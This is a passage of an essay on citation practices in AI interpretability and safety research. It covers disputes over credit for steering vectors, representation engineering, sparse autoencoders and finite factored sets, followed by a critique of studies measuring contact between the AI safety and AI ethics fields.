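Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who comments on the forum as "Dan H", asked whether posts of this kind could have more thorough related-work sections. He had misread the layout and thought the section covered only two papers, when it covered 14, some of them in footnotes. But he was also thinking of a specific paper on "task arithmetic", which Turner's team had mentioned only in a footnote.

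Task arithmetic uses the same subtraction on a model's weights. A researcher trains a model further on some task, subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and adds the difference to a model to strengthen the behaviour or subtracts it to weaken the behaviour. One commenter replied that the procedure is very different in practice because it requires training on a lot of data, while steering needs only a few runs of the model. Hendrycks agreed that steering was more efficient but wanted to know whether it performed as well. The commenter thought a referee could sensibly request a direct comparison, for example on reducing toxic output.

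Another commenter made the objection more fully, pointing out that researchers had been changing the behaviour of image models with such vectors for years. One had found a "smile vector" by subtracting the average representation of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. The commenter saw all these methods as variations on one idea, and thought that even averaging and optimisation differed little, since averaging is roughly equivalent to one step of optimisation. Turner's team had cited most of this work, but the commenter complained that they had still presented their method as "a new way of interacting" with language models, which could mislead readers who didn't know the earlier research.

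Turner's team therefore named its closest predecessor, but it is less clear whether the team adequately described what was new. Turner said he wrote the section while thinking about this commenter's earlier complaint that forum posts often had unclear or missing sections on prior work. This is unusually direct evidence that public criticism changed what a forum author wrote, but the complaint was about LessWrong in general, and Turner didn't mention causal scrubbing.

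The readers also disagreed about what standard a forum post should meet. One thought it silly to expect journal standards. Another suggested treating a post as a journal submission and the comments as its peer review. By that standard, an omission from the first version is forgivable if the authors fix it. Turner's team fixed its post by moving references out of the footnotes and adding a paragraph on task arithmetic, but Redwood never added a reference to Geiger to the causal scrubbing post.

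When the team turned the post into a research paper, they named Subramani and colleagues in the abstract, along with a 2023 paper by Hernandez and colleagues that edits facts by adding vectors. They again said their method differed in not using optimisation. In the post, the precedent had appeared only in the appendix.

### Representation engineering

Five months later, Hendrycks faced a similar complaint. In October 2023, he, Andy Zou and others published a paper on representation engineering, which covers reading concepts such as honesty from a model's activations and changing the activations to control its behaviour. Yonatan Belinkov welcomed the paper as important but criticised it for ignoring about five years of research.

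For the reading half, the team used linear artificial tomography, which compares activations on contrasting inputs and finds a direction v along which they differ most. The dot product v·h then scores a new activation h, much as a linear probe does. The main difference is that an ordinary linear probe finds its direction by learning to predict labels.

One participant in a forum discussion, *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, expected an ordinary linear classifier to work about as well for what Alexander, a popular blogger, had called "mind reading", though it might need more data. The same participant noted that Zou and his co-authors had also used their directions to edit the model, which researchers who train classifiers don't normally do. But adding directions to change a model's behaviour also had precedents, including work by Subramani and by Turner's team.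 Zou and his co-authors could most easily claim credit for combining reading with editing and for the range of safety problems to which they applied the combination.

If Belinkov was right, this is a clear failure of the test. The paper came out after mid-2023, an expert in the older literature had to point out the omission, and one of its authors had recently asked other people for better related-work sections. Evidently, a team can know the norm and still not satisfy every reader. However, Belinkov made this judgement in a short social media thread, and a probing specialist may expect more discussion of probing than other readers would.

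### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic researchers and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham made sparse autoencoders popular in 2023, partly as a way to undo superposition. In symbols, as *Methodological disaster zone* explains, an autoencoder tries to rebuild an activation x from a much longer list of numbers h, most of them zero:

x ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a direction from the learned dictionary, and hᵢ measures how strongly it is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, a successful autoencoder would turn two numbers into three, one for each feature.

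Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven NLP papers on sparse encodings, published from 2018 to 2023. Subramanian and colleagues set a close precedent in 2018 when they trained sparse autoencoders on word embeddings to make the embeddings easier to interpret. A word embedding is one fixed vector for each word, whereas an activation inside a transformer depends on all the preceding text, so the 2023 work applied the idea to a harder object and on a larger scale. Other papers in the list are less closely related. For example, De Cao and colleagues looked for small sets of neurons that would change a model's behaviour if altered.

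This shows that the idea had a history in NLP, but not that the 2023 papers failed to credit it, and Saphra and Wiegreffe don't accuse them of that. They argue more specifically that an old objection to probes also applies to sparse autoencoders, which they treat as a kind of unsupervised probe. The objection is that finding a feature in an activation doesn't prove the network uses it. In 2024 other researchers called for testing autoencoder features with causal interventions, as NLP researchers had done for probes since 2018.

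Complaints about rediscovery continued after mid-2023. In 2024, Tim Davidson wrote on social media that it was exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic interpretability community rediscover manifolds, which are curved surfaces on which a network may arrange related concepts. A forum commenter was later unsurprised by the disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, and asked why researchers didn't read more widely in explainable machine learning and causal discovery. Neither named a paper with a missing citation, though Davidson recommended work that he thought would save the newcomers some steps.

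#### A comparison from 2025

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced *AXBENCH*, a benchmark covering most of these methods. In the abstract, they named linear artificial tomography, linear probes, supervised steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, and observed that there was no benchmark for comparing them directly. They found that even simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders did.

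Belinkov complained in 2023 that the representation engineering paper overlooked better baselines, and Hendrycks asked Turner's team for experimental comparisons. Wu and colleagues supplied comparisons of this kind. This counts as a pass, and it is more useful than a paragraph of citations because a reader who sees a new method and an old one scored on the same task can judge how much the new one adds, whatever the methods are called.

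But most of the team worked at Stanford, and it included Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, who had applied causal abstraction to neural networks. They already knew the academic literature. Their paper shows that such comparisons had become possible and interesting by 2025, but it isn't evidence that forum-based researchers had changed their habits. Neither is the 2026 paper on interactions between mediators by Vaidvanathan and colleagues. They credited epidemiologists from the start, but their team included causal inference specialists.

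### Finite factored sets

Casper's 2023 post also started an argument about research outside interpretability. In 2021, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had introduced finite factored sets as an alternative to Pearl's causal graphs. A commenter wrote that the posts about finite factored sets never mentioned causal representation learning, an academic field the commenter thought was addressing the same question.

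Causal representation learning is for cases where nobody has specified the causal variables. Someone who draws a causal graph starts with a list of variables, such as a drug, a headache and a disease, but a robot with a camera starts with pixels and has to discover that the scene contains objects with positions. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) describes causal representation learning as going from this kind of unstructured data to causally relevant variables. In research on learning causal abstractions, by contrast, researchers start with two causal models and look for a mapping between them.

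#### How factored sets work

Garrabrant represents the set of possible outcomes as a product of independent factors. If someone tosses three coins, which may be biased, each coin is a factor and any fact about the tosses is a variable. A variable's history is, in the simplest case, the smallest set of factors that determines it. The variable "whether the first two coins match" has the history {1, 2}, and the result of the third coin has the history {3}. These histories don't overlap, so the two variables are independent however the coins are biased.

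The number of heads on the second and third coins has the history {2, 3}, which shares coin 2 with the first variable's history. With fair coins, that number happens to be independent of whether the first two coins match, but with biased coins it usually isn't. The method therefore finds only the independences that come from the structure of a situation, not those that depend on particular probabilities.

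This helps with variables that are functions of other variables, which causal graphs handle badly. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, give a short proof of the difficulty. Let X be a list of numbers, such as the energies of the particles in a gas. Let Y be their average, and let Z be Y plus some random noise, like a thermometer reading. Then two things are true:

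- Once Y is known, X gives no further information about Z.
- Once X is known, Y gives no further information about Z, because X already determines Y.

D-separation is the rule for reading independence from a causal graph. Under that rule, these two facts together would imply that Z is independent of X and Y altogether. But the thermometer reading depends on the temperature, so no causal graph can represent exactly the independences in this example. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their criterion does represent them, and that it gives the same answers as d-separation in the cases d-separation covers.

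#### What the critics wanted, and what changed

Another participant in the 2023 discussion asked the commenter to show where academics had already done this. The commenter conceded that finite factored sets were a distinct approach and might contribute something new, but argued that hundreds of researchers were working on the same underlying question and that people who didn't know their work were unlikely to improve on it.

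This charge was weaker than the one about causal scrubbing, where both groups had performed the same operation. Two theories can address the same question independently, so a missing citation here was more a loss of context for readers than a denial of credit for a method.

By December 2024, Garrabrant and his co-authors had supplied much of that context. They presented factored space models as a reframing of finite factored sets, and their related-work section discussed causal abstraction, earlier attempts to model deterministic relationships, and causal graphs. They explained why researchers on causal abstraction need a separate mapping between levels, while factored space models put variables from both levels in one structure. They also mentioned that other researchers had used causal abstraction to interpret neural networks. One of the closest precedents they named also uses independence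 between functions of variables, but only for two binary variables.

The paper gave causal representation learning less attention. Its introduction cites the field as one where deterministic relationships are unavoidable, but the paper doesn't compare the field's methods with its own. The commenter had asked for engagement with that literature, so the improvement is partial. This was a formal paper with co-authors at universities in Amsterdam and Frankfurt, and it came out 22 months after the complaint. The complaint, the time that had passed, the formal format or the university co-authors could explain the fuller citations, so the paper counts as a correction rather than an unprompted example of good citation.

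### The complaint about value learning

Another reader of Casper's post saw similar isolation in alignment research on value learning. Inverse reinforcement learning, one of its main tools, tries to infer what people want from how they behave. For example, a system might infer from someone's driving how they weigh speed against safety. The reader didn't name a forum post or the academic paper it should have cited, so the test can't be applied.

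Later evidence shows some contact in this area, though with AI ethics rather than reinforcement learning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics researchers engaged with each other's work most directly on the subject of values. Among papers that seriously tried to connect the two fields, about 25% dealt with learning rewards and about 31% with moral reasoning, compared with roughly 10% for each topic among papers that gave the other field little attention. Some of these authors applied a safety technique to an ethical question, such as whose values a model should learn. Others rejected the attempt to combine many people's values into one target.

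### How much contact do AI safety and AI ethics have?

Two studies have much larger samples than any collection of forum disputes. Both examine the divide between AI safety, which often concerns loss of control and catastrophic risks, and AI ethics, which has concentrated on fairness, accountability and present harms.

#### Who writes papers together?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

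They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. They report that 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same field. Chains of co-authors connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs in five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

The 83.1% is partly a product of the method. Authors get their labels from the keywords in their papers, and the same papers link them to each other. Two people who wrote both of their papers together will always have the same label, whatever the subject. Shuffling the labels removes this resemblance, so it can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from shared papers.

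Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few well-connected authors hold the two fields together. They measured how many of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors pass through the best-connected people:

| Authors | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The actual figures are only slightly higher than those with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration would exist even if the labels had nothing to do with who works with whom. In any co-authorship network, a few prolific people connect many of the others.

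#### Who refers to the other field?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the contents of 3,555 papers. Of these, 1,775 were all the papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The other 1,780 came from an existing collection of safety papers, which they extended with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score almost every paper from 1 to 4 on how directly its authors engaged with the other field's positions, and again on how far they integrated the two fields' ideas. Papers that scored 1 or 2 on both scales went into a category called disengagement, which contained 95.4% of the papers. The remaining 163 fell into three smaller categories.

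| | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Refer to it, but still count as disengaged | 21% | 34% |
| High engagement, low integration ("radical confrontation") | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Low engagement, high integration ("compartmentalized coexistence") | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| High engagement, high integration ("critical bridging") | 1.19% | 2.14% |

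More than a quarter of all the papers referred to the other field but are still among the 95.4% counted as disengaged. A paper that cites the other field in its related-work section without discussing its positions gets an engagement score of 2, so it usually counts as disengaged. Safety authors referred to ethics more often than ethics authors referred to safety, but ethics authors were over four times as likely to reject the other field's approach outright.

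The scores also depend on fine judgements. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed and changed their own scores if they found the reasons persuasive. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the two sets of scores were no longer independent.

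Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 about their work. They found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than others did and valued research with human participants less. Since they recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, the wider population may be more divided than their sample. Their paper also passes the citation test, since they named both earlier studies and explained that these had analysed publications, while they wanted to learn about the researchers' reasons.

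#### Why contact is different from credit

Credit is missing only when a later work shares a method or result with an earlier one that it should have cited. Most pairs of papers in these datasets have no such connection. For example, a paper on how facial recognition fails on some groups of people doesn't need to cite one on hidden backdoors in neural networks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention that researchers in separate fields may rediscover one another's tools without citing them, but they didn't count how often this happens.

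A safety paper that borrows a statistical test from an ethics paper and cites it correctly, but doesn't discuss it further, gets an engagement score of 2 and counts as disengaged. A paper that carefully reconciles the two fields could omit the source of its main technique and still count as critical bridging.

Co-authorship also misses some engagement with earlier work. In 2023, Redwood's researchers compared path patching with Geiger's method in detail, though they hadn't written a paper with him. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their co-authorship network doesn't measure the intellectual influence that citations record. They chose co-authorship partly because they considered citations a noisy signal.

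Neither study helps much with the period after the causal scrubbing dispute, either. Their main figures pool several years, so they don't show whether contact increased after 2023. Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the papers they reviewed may not reflect what happens on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.
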